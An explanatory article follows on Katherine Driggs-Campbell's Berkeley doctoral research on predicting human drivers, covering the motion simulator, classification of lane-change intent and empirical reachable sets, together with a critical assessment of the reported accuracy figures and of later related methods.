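# Katherine Driggs-Campbell's doctoral work on driver modeling and trustworthy autonomy

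## The problem of predicting drivers and the Berkeley simulator, 2012 to 2015

Katherine Driggs-Campbell is an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who studies robots and automated vehicles that operate around people. She earned a master's degree in 2015 and a doctorate in May 2017 at the University of California, Berkeley, where the roboticist Ruzena Bajcsy advised her. She joined Illinois in 2019 after a postdoctoral position at Stanford. Her doctoral thesis, *Tools for Trustworthy Autonomy*, is about how a machine can predict what a human driver will do, and how an automated car should behave so that the people around it can predict and trust it.

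Driggs-Campbell's thesis rests on the assumption that self-driving cars would reach the public soon, but in increments. She also expected automated cars to have to share the road with human-driven ones, a situation called mixed traffic. Her 2017 research statement, *Towards Trustworthy Autonomy*, gave the active safety systems already on sale as an example of an early increment. A partly automated car has to anticipate its own driver, and an automated car in mixed traffic has to anticipate the drivers of other cars. Both need a description of human driving that is accurate and narrow enough for a controller to use.

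Driggs-Campbell's thesis abstract lists trustworthiness alongside predictability and robust control as something a system needs "to improve cooperation and interaction", and the evidence for it comes from user studies in a motion simulator. The abstract of a talk she gave at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory, refers to improving trustworthiness "from the user's perspective". So a trustworthy car, in this work, is roughly one that people can anticipate and are willing to rely on. Such a car may still be unsafe, since people can misplace their trust. In February 2026, the Grainger College of Engineering (2026) at Illinois reported her view that no agreed standard or test exists for how safe driverless cars are compared with human drivers.

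Prediction is hard because people "tend to defy expected behaviors", as Driggs-Campbell put it in the abstract of another talk, *Trustworthy Autonomy* (2019), and because they violate many of the standard assumptions of robotics. She also discussed the social side of driving and the practical work of collecting training data on a TWIML AI podcast episode, *Modeling Human Drivers for Autonomous Vehicles with Katie Driggs-Campbell* (2017).

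### One path or every path

A car with a driver is a human-in-the-loop system: its behavior depends on a person's actions as well as on the machine. Engineers write the motion of such a car as

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$$

where $x_k$ is the state of the car at time step $k$ (its position, heading and speed), $u_k$ is the steering, throttle and brake input, and $f$ is the physics that turns one state into the next. Engineers can usually write down a decent $f$. The trouble is $u$, because it comes from the driver. A driver model fills the gap with a mathematical description that predicts what a driver will do in a given situation. There are a great many of these. Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020), in *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior*, reviewed 200 and grouped them by task, chiefly estimating the current state of traffic, estimating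 drivers' intentions and traits, and predicting motion.

A driver model would be most useful to a controller if it could predict a single path, showing exactly where a car will be in, say, two seconds. Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets*, call such a prediction maximally informative but give it a negligible chance of working reliably because people vary so much. Placing a probability distribution around the path helps only if drivers follow the assumed distribution, and often they do not.

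In control theory, a vehicle's reachable set contains every state the vehicle could enter within a given time, under stated limits on its inputs and disturbances. Using this set avoids relying on a single predicted path. If the limits are right, the real car cannot end up outside the set, so a set with no obstacle in it proves that no collision can happen in that time. The proof doesn't hold if the limits are too tight, but setting them too loosely makes the set needlessly large.

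Even with correct limits, the set of positions a car could reach grows quickly. If a car can accelerate sideways at up to 5 meters per second squared, for example, it can move $\tfrac{1}{2}(5)t^2$ meters to either side in $t$ seconds. That is about 0.6 meters after half a second, 3.6 meters (roughly a full highway lane) after 1.2 seconds, and 10 meters after two seconds. A controller that treated every position in that set as a place the car might go would detect a threat in almost any ordinary traffic.

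As Driggs-Campbell and colleagues describe it, Volvo's City Safety collision-mitigation system operates in city driving, below 35 miles per hour. It computes the car's reachable set for the next 500 milliseconds and checks whether any detected object lies inside. A car at 35 miles per hour covers only about 8 meters in that time, so the set is small and an object inside it is an emergency. The driver's intent hardly matters because there is little time left to act. At high speed, the set becomes so large that a system built on it would interfere constantly.

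City Safety can treat the driver as a disturbance, an unknown input that might take any value within its limits. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues argue that a highway system cannot, because the driver has too much influence over where the car goes next. Such a system needs a set that covers the driver's *likely* actions, much smaller than the reachable set but wide enough that the real path rarely falls outside it. In most of the thesis's modeling work, including the "empirical reachable sets" named in the 2017 paper's title, Driggs-Campbell tries to build such a set.

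### Correcting the driver only when necessary

Bajcsy's group was already working on this problem when Driggs-Campbell arrived at Berkeley. The group studied semi-autonomous vehicles, which a person drives but in which automation can warn, assist or briefly take control. *Safe semi-autonomous control with enhanced driver modeling*, by Vasudevan, Shia and colleagues (2012), divided the task between two components. One uses observations of the driver's posture to predict where the car may go, and the other decides when the controller should step in. Driggs-Campbell co-authored the journal paper that followed, *Semiautonomous Vehicular Control Using Driver Modeling* by Shia, Gao and colleagues (2014). The paper makes the criticism of existing systems described above, that a controller that plans for the driver as if for "a malicious agent" can act only in a restricted range of situations. It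 argues that better safety requires assessing threats further ahead.

*Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (2014), by Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, describes how the driver model works. A Microsoft Kinect, a camera that also measures depth, records the positions of the driver's wrists, elbows and shoulders over the past two seconds. The model pairs these with a description of the next four seconds of road: its edges and curvature, any obstacles, and the car's distance from the center of its lane. During training, an algorithm called k-means sorts the recorded moments into groups of similar moments, without hand labeling. It sorts first by road situation, into 50 groups, and then by posture, into 3 groups within each of those, for 150 in all. Each group is a mode, a distinct driver state or situation with its own typical behavior. Sorting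 by road first lets researchers compare the same driver on the same kind of bend with both hands on the wheel and with a phone in one of them.

To make a prediction, the model finds the mode that matches the present moment and retrieves how this driver steered in the 1.2 seconds after each recorded moment in that mode. The data has a steering angle every 30 milliseconds, so each response contains about 40 angles. A simplified model of a car traveling at about 60 miles per hour turns each response into a predicted path. In an example that Sadigh and colleagues plot, some paths stay in the lane, some drift out of it and some veer into the lane on the left.

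The controller then compares the bundle with the safe part of the road. In the project slides, *Cars, Drivers and the Road*, Bajcsy describes a constraint function that marks where the car may safely travel and an intervention function that acts when the predicted path meets an obstacle. Otherwise the driver keeps control. When the controller acts, it looks for safe steering that differs as little as possible from the driver's predicted steering.

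Shia and colleagues tested the system on multiple drivers and found that including posture was useful, as measured by how informative the predictions were and how much the interventions helped. In an earlier workshop paper, *Probabilistic driver modeling to characterize human behavior for semiautonomous framework* (2013), Driggs-Campbell, Shia and others reported accuracy of up to 90% for this kind of prediction and concluded that people tend to drive in a reproducible manner. Accuracy alone is hard to interpret for a predicted set, since a wide enough set will contain any path. The 1.2-second horizon is a clearer gain. It is more than twice what City Safety used, and at 60 miles per hour it covers about 32 meters of road. Sadigh and colleagues compare it to human reaction time, though, so it is still a short warning.

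Sadigh and colleagues also examined how far to trust probabilities estimated from so little driving. Their subjects drove four courses in CarSim, a commercial car simulation program, which yielded over an hour of training data. For each mode, they calculated the share of predicted paths ending in each part of the road. If 10 paths in 100 leave the road, the estimated probability of leaving is 0.10. They then added a margin to each estimate. At a confidence level of 95%, their simplest method turns an estimate $p$ into the range from $0.95p$ to $1.05p$. Finally, they chained the estimates along a stretch of road with a right and a left turn and found the worst case using a model checker, a program that calculates whether, or with what probability, a system reaches a given state.

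The calculated probability of leaving the road was higher for distracted drivers than for attentive ones, by an amount that varied from driver to driver, and an obstacle in the lane raised it for everyone. The results also depended considerably on how the researchers handled uncertainty. Leaving out the uncertainty margins gave markedly lower probabilities of danger, which they considered potentially too optimistic, while simple percentage margins raised the figures so much that they risked being overly conservative. The researchers preferred a statistical method that admits only probabilities reasonably consistent with the recorded counts, which gave results between the two. The results cover three subjects, and drivers counted as attentive if their pose suggested that both hands were on the wheel, even if they were lost in thought.

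### The motion simulator

The group had collected its early data in computer simulation because researchers cannot tell people to text while driving a real car. The subjects' main complaint was that the simulation did not feel real. *Experimental Design for Human-in-the-Loop Driving Simulations*, a January 2014 report by Driggs-Campbell, Bellegarda and colleagues, describes what the group set up in response. Driggs-Campbell's master's thesis has the same title.

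The driver sits on a Force Dynamics 401CR, a motorized platform that pitches forward and back, rolls from side to side, turns, and moves up and down. Three angled screens show the road ahead. The driver's steering and pedal inputs go to PreScan, an industry simulation program, which calculates how the car would move. A short script sends the car's rotation to a second computer that controls the platform. The loop runs 200 times a second. Most university driving simulators at the time were stationary, but the group wanted motion feedback because it was designing active safety systems, which change how a car moves.

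Several instruments record what the driver is doing. The steering wheel cover has four touch sensors made of conductive paint, which report every 10 milliseconds whether a hand is on them. The group tested five resistors with a hand at six distances from zero to 10 centimeters, and chose the one that gave no signal until the hand touched the wheel. A phone app distracts the driver by ringing at random intervals of 30 to 60 seconds with a question to answer by text. It logs when the driver picks up the phone, touches the screen and puts the phone down. Researchers can add a Kinect or eye-tracking glasses. Simulated radar and lane sensors record the surroundings, and the group chose them to resemble hardware that a real car could carry.

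The simulator, in effect a tilting chair, had strict safety rules. The platform would not start unless the gate was closed and the seat belt fastened. There were two emergency stop switches, and a waist-high fence kept observers back. Simulated obstacles could be animals, vehicles or objects, but never people, to avoid distressing subjects.

The simulator's platform tilts and turns but does not travel, so it can only suggest the sustained push of hard braking. The group adjusted most of the forces until several drivers said they felt right. For the pedals, it aimed for a stop from 60 miles per hour in four seconds and acceleration to 60 in twelve. The report does not compare how people drive on the platform with how they drive on a road. The simulated radar returns the exact distance, speed and heading of every object in the scene, whereas a real sensor misses things and makes errors. A prediction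 method that does well with the simulated inputs may do worse in a car.

Other limits apply to any simulator. Subjects know that a crash can't hurt them, which could make them bolder or less careful. The experimenters decide when the phone rings, while a driver on a real road can wait for a quiet stretch before picking it up. Simulator results are good evidence about differences under controlled conditions, such as the same driver on the same road with and without a phone, but much weaker evidence about how often drivers behave in a given way on real roads.

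### Adding the driver's state and the scene

Driggs-Campbell, Shia and Bajcsy (2015) presented a testbed for collecting realistic driving data safely in *Improved driver modeling for human-in-the-loop vehicular control*, a paper for ICRA, a large annual robotics conference. They also extended the earlier set predictions. The new model accounts for the driver's mental state, the car's situation and the surrounding environment, and it covers intersections as well as highways. Intersections are a harder test in one respect, because cars approaching at the same speed and position may turn left, turn right or continue straight. As before, the model is tailored to an individual driver.

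The three report "extremely high accuracy" over long time horizons, but the way the 2015 method drew its predicted sets is a reason to be careful with that phrase. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues explain in their 2017 paper that the method used the outermost recorded positions at each moment as the edges of the set. A set drawn this way contains every path in the training data by construction, and a single wild swerve widens it for every later prediction. They call the result conservative, which is a milder form of the problem with reachable sets.

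Bajcsy regarded low-level control of the car as solved and listed the driver's "intent and decision making in complex road situations" among the open problems. Even an attentive driver closing on a slower car may brake or pull out to pass, and a prediction set wide enough to cover both is of little use to a controller. Driggs-Campbell next modeled driver intent to tell the two cases apart.

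## Recognizing when a driver means to change lanes, 2015 to 2016

Many earlier researchers tried to recognize a coming lane change by watching the driver and the car. McCall, Wipf and colleagues (2005), for example, inferred intent from the driver's head movements, the car's lane position and other measurements of the car, and tested the system on real freeway data. In *Identifying Modes of Intent from Driver Behaviors in Dynamic Environments*, Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy (2015) looked mainly at the surrounding traffic instead. If drivers change lanes because of what other cars are doing, the positions and speeds of those cars should show when a change is coming.

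### Three modes

Their model is a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with a discrete mode that changes the rules of that motion. The paper writes the motion as

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k) + g_q(x_k, u_k)$$

where $x_k$ and $u_k$ are the car's state and the driver's input, as before, and $q$ is the current mode. The function $f$ describes the car, and $g_q$ is the control law, which describes how the driver acts on it. Only $g_q$ changes with the mode. A driver who is keeping to the lane steers toward its center, for instance, while a driver who is changing lanes steers toward the next one.

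The paper divides driving on a two-lane, one-way road outside a city into three modes: lane keeping, preparing to change lanes, and lane changing. A driver in the preparing mode has begun planning a lane change and is waiting for the right moment. Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy compare the start of this mode to switching on the turn signal.

They added the preparing mode because earlier methods usually tied the prediction to a fixed length of time. Those methods picked a visible event, such as the car leaving its lane, and trained a program on the few seconds before it. But the time a driver waits varies. A driver stuck behind a truck may wait ten seconds for a gap, while one with a clear lane alongside goes at once. With a preparing mode, the warning can last as long as the wait. The mode also reflects how people on the road notice that a driver wants to move over even before the turn signal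 comes on.

The model does not use the driver's steering, pedals or posture, because Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy also wanted to use it to decide when an automated car should change lanes. A model that needed those inputs would work only in a car with a human driver. Without them, the model learns what a driver usually does in a situation, which can differ from what the driver means to do now. The same traffic may lead a driver to change lanes on one occasion and stay put on another, but a model given only the traffic produces the same output both times.

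The paper also assumes that drivers never change lanes spontaneously when no other cars are nearby. In a road study published by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, researchers sorted lane changes into eleven types. Some were responses to a slow car ahead, but drivers also changed lanes to enter the road, prepare to exit or return to a preferred lane, all of which they can do on an empty road. The 2015 model has no information about routes or exits. The experiment could not expose this problem because its road was straight and the researchers used traffic to prompt the lane changes.

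### From nearby cars to a mode

The program considers cars within 50 meters of the ego vehicle, the car whose driver it is modeling. It lists them in a fixed order: the car ahead in the same lane, the car ahead in the other lane, and the car behind in the other lane. A placeholder fills any empty position. The list has no position for a car directly behind the ego vehicle.

For each car, the program calculates relative position and speed, along with four measures based on time:

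$$\text{TTC}_i = \frac{d_i}{v_e}, \quad \text{THW}_i = \frac{v_e}{d_i}, \quad \text{rTTC}_i = \frac{d_i}{v_i}, \quad \text{rTHW}_i = \frac{v_i}{d_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance to car $i$, $v_e$ is the ego vehicle's speed and $v_i$ is the difference in speed between the two cars. The abbreviations stand for "time-to-collision" and "time headway", with "r" for relative, but the paper uses them unconventionally. If the ego vehicle is traveling at 15 meters per second and another car is 30 meters ahead, the paper's TTC is 2 seconds. This is the time the ego vehicle needs to cover the gap, which most researchers call time headway. The paper's THW is the reciprocal, 0.5 per second. If the car ahead is 5 meters per second slower, rTTC is 6 seconds. This is the time until the cars collide if neither changes speed, which is what "time to collision" usually means.

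The reciprocals can make classification easier, although they add no new information. When two cars travel at nearly the same speed, rTTC becomes very large, while rTHW approaches zero.

Evidence from real roads supports this choice of measurements. *Modeling Slow Lead Vehicle Lane Changing*, based on a driving field experiment, found that the best overall model used the distances to the cars ahead and behind in the adjacent lane, the time to collision with the car ahead, and the turn signal. The first three have close counterparts in the 2015 model. Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy left out the turn signal because it is a driver input.

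They then trained three kinds of classifier, programs that learn from labeled examples to assign new cases to a category. A support vector machine finds the boundary that separates the modes with the widest margin. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. Logistic regression estimates the probability of each mode, which suits moments when a driver is between two of them. All three classify the present moment without using a window of recent driving. Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy also trained separate classifiers for different numbers of nearby cars, but this made no difference. Using separate modes for the left and right lanes, six in all, gave promising results, but they kept three modes for simplicity.

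### Drivers labeling their own intent

Five people drove in the Berkeley motion simulator for two one-hour sessions each, trying to hold a speed between 15 and 20 meters per second (about 34 to 45 miles per hour). The researchers put one to three other cars on the road and varied their positions and speeds. In some runs the car ahead slowed down, and the driver could change lanes only if the next lane had room. Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy wanted cases like these, close to the point where a driver switches from braking to changing lanes. Each driver made about 200 lane changes, with data recorded 60 times a second.

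The drivers labeled the data as they drove, pressing a button on the steering wheel when they began preparing to change lanes and a paddle when they began the change. This gives a more direct record of intent than any rule based on the car's path. However, having to announce a plan may change how a driver carries it out, for example by separating preparation from action more sharply than usual. Drivers might also press the button late when traffic is demanding. The paper does not compare these sessions with driving without labels.

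Driggs-Campbell and colleagues used a less intrusive method in their 2017 paper, which drew on 1,000 lane changes by ten drivers. They took the labels from the turn signal and dropped the preparing mode, leaving only lane keeping and lane changing. Many classification methods gave similar results, so the choice of classifier probably mattered less than the choice of labels.

The 2015 data gives some support for a separate preparing mode. When drivers were keeping their lane, they stayed nearer its center and tended to edge away from traffic, but when preparing to change lanes, they drifted toward the lane they wanted. The difference was statistically significant, with a p-value far below 0.01. That figure probably overstates the evidence, because the test assumes independent measurements and a car hardly moves sideways in the sixtieth of a second between them. The direction of the drift is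 more persuasive, since it is a cue other drivers could see.

### Warning time and accuracy

On average, the drivers reported that they were preparing to change lanes 2.66 seconds before the car left its lane, and that they were changing lanes 1.52 seconds before it did. At the speeds in the experiment, a car travels about 40 to 53 meters in 2.66 seconds. The start of preparation varied much more from driver to driver, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds, compared with 0.28 seconds for the start of the lane change.

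The paper also reports that drivers spent an average of 3.05 seconds preparing, which is hard to reconcile with the other two figures. If all three described the same lane changes, preparation would begin about 4.6 seconds before the car left its lane (3.05 plus 1.52). The paper does not explain the difference. The 3.05-second average may include times when a driver prepared to change lanes and then gave up.

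These times come from the drivers' button presses, so they show how much warning a perfect classifier could give. The paper does not give these averages for the real classifiers, but it reports that the support vector machine usually left the lane-keeping mode later than the other two, though still before the maneuver.

For a classifier, accuracy means the share of moments to which it assigns the right mode. The paper gives these results, in percent, for one driver on data the classifiers had not seen in training:

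| Classifier | Overall | One car nearby | Two cars nearby | Three cars nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.9 | 92.1 |
| Random forest | 88.9 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 91.7 |
| Logistic regression | 87.2 | 86.1 | 85.4 | 88.7 |

The three scores are close. The support vector machine also switched modes more smoothly. The random forest tended to flicker between modes near the boundaries, and it did better on the complete dataset than on the test data, a sign that it had partly memorized its training examples. Logistic regression scored lowest, but its probabilities shifted gradually as a lane change approached.

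An accuracy of 89.5% is less impressive than it looks, because drivers spend most of their time keeping their lane. If each of the 200 lane changes took 4 seconds after about 3 seconds of preparation, the two modes together would fill about 23 minutes of a two-hour recording. A program that always predicted "lane keeping" would then be right about 80% of the time. This estimate is rough, and it would be lower if the researchers discarded the time between runs. The paper also plots the results for each mode separately to remove this bias.

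The car's own motion may also have made classification easier. Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy write that relying on heading would make the model less portable, but they list heading relative to the road among the features they considered. Recognizing a lane change after the car has begun to turn toward the next lane is useful, but much easier than recognizing the driver's intention beforehand.

### One driver or all drivers

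Accuracy varied widely among the five drivers. When Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy trained a single model on all the drivers' data, they found "extremely poor performance". They suggested that a practical system could use an "expert driver", meaning one whose behavior produces a reliable model, as a standard for judging other drivers or as an example for an automated car to follow. But a driver who is easy to predict may still drive badly, for example by always pulling out too close to the next car.

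The combined model's failure limits the method's use in mixed traffic. A car can learn its owner's habits over months, but an automated car has no labeled recordings of the strangers it meets on the highway, so it needs a model that works for people in general. Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy returned to this problem in *Comparing Generalized Models of Driver Intent in Dynamic Environments*, a paper for the 2016 IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium. The 2017 paper still focused on models of individual drivers. Its method for predicting sets of paths depends on identifying the mode correctly, so errors in recognizing intent would cause errors in the predicted paths.

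With only five drivers, it is hard to tell why the combined model failed. Drivers may need different gaps before they change lanes. These five may also have used the button differently, as the wide variation in their preparation times suggests. Different button use would give similar moments conflicting labels in the combined data, and no classifier could learn those well.

### Recognition in recorded traffic

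A more recent system worked across many drivers. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Intention-Driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-Traffic Environments*, used camera recordings of traffic on Interstate 80 in California. They extracted 307 lane changes and cut the recordings into 5,295 two-second windows. A neural network classified each window as lane keeping or lane changing, using the motion of the car, the car ahead and the car behind in the target lane. The system also sorted drivers into aggressive, normal and conservative styles and estimated how willing they were to cooperate.

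The system reached 94.2% accuracy and found 92% of the lane-changing windows. A set of hand-written rules reached only 61.9%, less than the 69% a program would score by always outputting "lane keeping". Modeling the differences between drivers helped only a little. When Qiu and colleagues removed parts of the system, a network that only imitated the recorded decisions reached 92.3%, and the full version reached 93.7% in the same test.

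The 94.2% is not directly comparable with the 89.5% from 2015. The newer system distinguishes only two modes and leaves out preparation, the mode with the least certain boundaries. It uses two seconds of motion, while the 2015 classifiers used a single moment. Its data includes only cars that changed lanes exactly once, and an algorithm marked the start and end of each change from the car's sideways speed. The network can therefore score well by recognizing cars that are already moving over.

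The test data may also not have been entirely new to the network. Qiu and colleagues describe splitting individual windows, rather than whole lane changes, between training and validation, so windows from one lane change could end up in both groups. They also report 270 misclassified windows. A fifth of the data is about 1,059 windows, which would contain only about 62 errors at 94.2% accuracy, so the 270 seem to include training data.

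Even so, one model for many drivers performed far better here than in 2015. The larger number of drivers and the simpler task probably both helped. The labels may have helped too, since the algorithm applied one rule to every car, while the five drivers in Berkeley each decided when they had begun preparing.

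## Predicting the set of paths a driver may take

Even after predicting that a driver will change lanes, a controller still needs to estimate where the car will be two seconds later. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues addressed this problem with the empirical reachable set, introduced in a May 2017 preprint and published in a journal in 2018. The set is the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the paths recorded from drivers in one mode. The group's 2015 method kept every recorded path, including extreme ones, whereas the newer method leaves out the paths that widen the region most.

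### Choosing which paths to leave out

The method starts with $N$ recorded paths from one mode, shifted so that they all begin at the same point. If $\alpha$ is the share of paths to retain, the problem is

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lambda(\Delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{x_i \in \Delta\} \ge \alpha$$

Here $\Delta$ is the predicted region, $\lambda(\Delta)$ is its area, and $x_i$ is the $i$-th path. The term $\mathbb{1}\{x_i \in \Delta\}$ equals 1 if the whole path lies inside the region and 0 otherwise. This formulation requires no model of the car and no assumption about how drivers' paths are distributed.

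A region could have any shape, so Driggs-Campbell and colleagues narrow the search to strips between an upper edge $\overline{x}$ and a lower edge $\underline{x}$, each with one value per time step. Each path gets a yes-or-no variable $b_i$, which is 1 if the strip must contain that path and 0 if the program may ignore it. The program then minimizes the area between the edges subject to

$$b_i(\overline{x} - x_i) \ge 0, \qquad b_i(\underline{x} - x_i) \le 0, \qquad \sum_i b_i \ge \alpha N$$

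The last constraint in the printed paper contains $N(1-\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ the share discarded. This conflicts with the paper's definition of the set and its results, where $\alpha$ is the share retained.

The first two constraints are awkward because they multiply two unknowns, $b_i$ and an edge. The researchers replace them with

$$\overline{x} - x_i \ge (1-b_i)(x_{\min} - x_i), \qquad \underline{x} - x_i \le (1-b_i)(x_{\max} - x_i)$$

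where $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest recorded values at each time step. If $b_i = 1$, the right-hand sides are zero and the edges must enclose the path, as before. If $b_i = 0$, the constraints only require the upper edge to be above the lowest recorded value and the lower edge to be below the highest, which is always true. Since $x_{\min}$, $x_{\max}$ and $x_i$ are known numbers, every constraint is now linear. The result is a mixed integer linear program, a standard type of problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

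In an invented example of what the program does, five drivers keep to their lane, and a sensor records each car's distance from the lane's center, in meters, at three time steps. The last column gives the sum of the strip's three widths after dropping only that row's path.

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum of widths without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
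| C | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| D | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

With all five paths, the widths are 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5 meters, for a total of 2.7. At $\alpha = 0.8$ the program may drop one path, and it drops E, leaving a strip 0.2 meters wide at each step. Dropping a second path would reduce the total by at most another 0.2 meters. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues use this leveling off to find what they call a typical set. Beyond that point, the program would be removing ordinary paths rather than outliers.

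### Speed and tests on known distributions

An exhaustive search tries every combination of paths to reject. With 100 paths and 4 to reject, there are about 3.9 million combinations, and the search took 310.9 seconds, while the program took 0.041 seconds. With 10 to reject, the program took 0.44 seconds, while an exhaustive search running at the same rate as the first would need more than 40 years. The program is faster because it uses branch and bound, which discards whole groups of combinations that cannot beat the best strip found so far.

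The method was still slow on large, dense datasets, where many nearby paths are hard to choose between, and the standard version often reached a 10-minute time limit. The researchers sped it up by computing the set for a high $\alpha$ and then searching only inside that set for the next lower one. This shortcut assumes that each smaller set lies within the larger one, which can fail if the data has two clusters. For example, if two paths run very close together on the left and three run slightly farther apart on the right, the tightest pair is on the left but the tightest trio is on the right.

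Driggs-Campbell and colleagues ran the program on random samples from known distributions to check that the sets were sensible. It found the dense regions well and rejected extreme values quickly. For a normal distribution, the set holding 68% of the data closely matched the band within one standard deviation of the mean. The match was worse for the band within two standard deviations, which they describe as holding 90% of the data. That band holds about 95%, so the incorrect figure may explain some of the mismatch.

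### Results for lane keeping and lane changing

The main test used the 1,000 simulated lane changes by ten drivers described earlier. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues scored each prediction in two ways. Accuracy is the share of new paths that lie wholly inside the predicted set. Precision measures how much smaller the set is than a generic one:

$$P = \frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{j=1}^{N_T}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda(\Delta_j)}{\lambda(\mathcal{R}(v_j))}\right)$$

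where $N_T$ is the number of new paths, $\Delta_j$ is the set predicted for path $j$, and $\mathcal{R}(v_j)$ is the reachable set of a car holding its current speed $v_j$. A precision of 0 means the prediction is no smaller than the generic set, and 1 means it has shrunk to nothing.

| Share retained ($\alpha$) | Lane keeping: accuracy | Lane keeping: precision | Lane changing: accuracy | Lane changing: precision |
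|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

For lane keeping, the best set used every recorded path. It contained 98% of new paths and was 64% smaller than the generic set. With a tenth of the recorded paths rejected, the set contained only 72% of new paths, so a set that holds 90% of the old paths may hold far fewer of the new ones. The program fits the edges as tightly as possible to its own data, and a new path counts as a miss if it crosses an edge at any moment. In the invented example, a driver 0.2 meters from the center at step 2 would fall outside the strip despite driving normally.

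Many of the extra misses were probably small. For lane keeping, the total distance by which paths strayed outside the set rose only from 0.14 to 0.17 meters as $\alpha$ fell from 1.0 to 0.9. A safety system could allow for errors of that size with a modest margin.

Outlier rejection worked better for lane changes. With every path retained, the set was only 11% smaller than the generic one, so it was almost useless to a controller. Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.7 raised precision from 0.43 to 0.62 and barely affected accuracy. But with an accuracy of 0.66, a third of lane changes still left the predicted set, and the total error was 1.69 meters. A set like this describes typical lane changes but can't be used to show that a collision is impossible.

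### Wrong modes and missing swerves

Driggs-Campbell and colleagues warn that the method depends heavily on identifying the mode correctly. In the terms used in Brown and colleagues' survey of driver models, the method predicts motion from a "point estimate" of the driver's intention, meaning that it treats the most likely mode as certain. A driver who is 55% likely to stay in the lane therefore gets the narrow lane-keeping set. Most of the surveyed models that estimate intention keep a probability for each option instead, which would let a controller prepare for the driver either staying in the lane or leaving it. The survey deliberately avoids comparing models' performance, so it doesn't rank the method against these alternatives.

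The method also assumes one typical behavior per mode. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a single strip must either cover both paths and the obstacle between them or leave out one of the paths.

The third caveat is that the program minimizes area. Paths with extreme steering widen the strip most, so the program rejects them first. It also favors paths that slow down, because a car that covers less ground needs a smaller region. Most of the prediction errors involved this forward distance. The steering bias matters more for safety, because a collision-avoidance system has to prepare for sudden swerves even though they may be rare, and any $\alpha$ below 1 allows the program to discard them.

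### Fitting the limits of a physical model

In *Data-driven reachability analysis for human-in-the-loop systems* (2017), Govindarajan and others at Berkeley tried to keep the physics of the car in the prediction. They used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which finds a reachable set by solving an equation for how its boundary moves outward over time. They fitted the limits on the driver's inputs to driving data instead of assuming the widest possible limits, and looked for the most precise set that also met requirements on accuracy and risk. In a lane-changing example, they built a set with over 85% accuracy and under 25% risk.

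Driggs-Campbell compares the two approaches in *Tools for Trustworthy Autonomy*. The physical model can fill in movements that nobody recorded, but someone has to supply the model. The empirical set needs only recorded paths and is limited to what they contain. An accuracy of 85% is close to the 84% that the empirical set reached for lane changes with every path retained, but this comparison is little help in judging which approach is better unless the sets are also similar in size.

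Later researchers kept developing the physical approach. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Andrea Bajcsy (not Ruzena) and colleagues (2019) address the danger that a robot will make confident but mistaken predictions because its initial assumptions about a person are wrong. In *Data-Driven Closed-Loop Reachability Analysis*, Choi, Byeon and Hwang (2025) account for how a person controls the machine, since leaving this out can make the reachable set too large.

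Reachable sets can also describe what a driver is still able to do. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) put people in a simulator where an oncoming car suddenly entered their lane. They used reachable sets to represent the remaining escape paths, given what the driver's car could do and what the other car might reasonably do. Drivers reliably took an escape path when it was fairly certain to stay open, but when it was uncertain they were less decisive and usually crashed. One typical behavior per mode also seems a poor description of emergency maneuvers, because earlier simulator studies that Johnson and colleagues review found large differences between drivers facing the same emergency.

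### Guaranteeing coverage with held-out paths

Conformal prediction is now a standard remedy for the drop from 0.98 to 0.72. It sets the size of a predicted region from data that wasn't used to draw it, which gives a guarantee about new cases.

To continue the invented example, suppose researchers draw the strip around paths A to D and then record 99 more paths. For each new path, they measure the farthest it goes beyond an edge at any step, counting the distance as negative if the path stays inside. They sort the 99 distances, take the 90th smallest, say 0.3 meters, and move both edges outward by that much. If the next path comes from the same source as those 99, it has at least a 90% chance of staying inside the widened strip. This is because its distance is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in the lowest 90 places it is at most 0.3 meters. The guarantee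 holds however badly the original strip was drawn, though a bad strip will need more widening.

In *Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors as Forward Reachable Set Estimators* (2025), Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues built on the 2017 work, which they credit with inspiring their definition of the reachable set as the smallest region with a given probability. They also count it among methods whose predictions lack calibration. Their system, FORCE-OPT, starts with a neural network that predicts several possible futures for a nearby car, each with a probability and an ellipse of likely positions. The system finds the ellipse sizes that hold the required probability in the least area, then uses conformal prediction to scale them all up.

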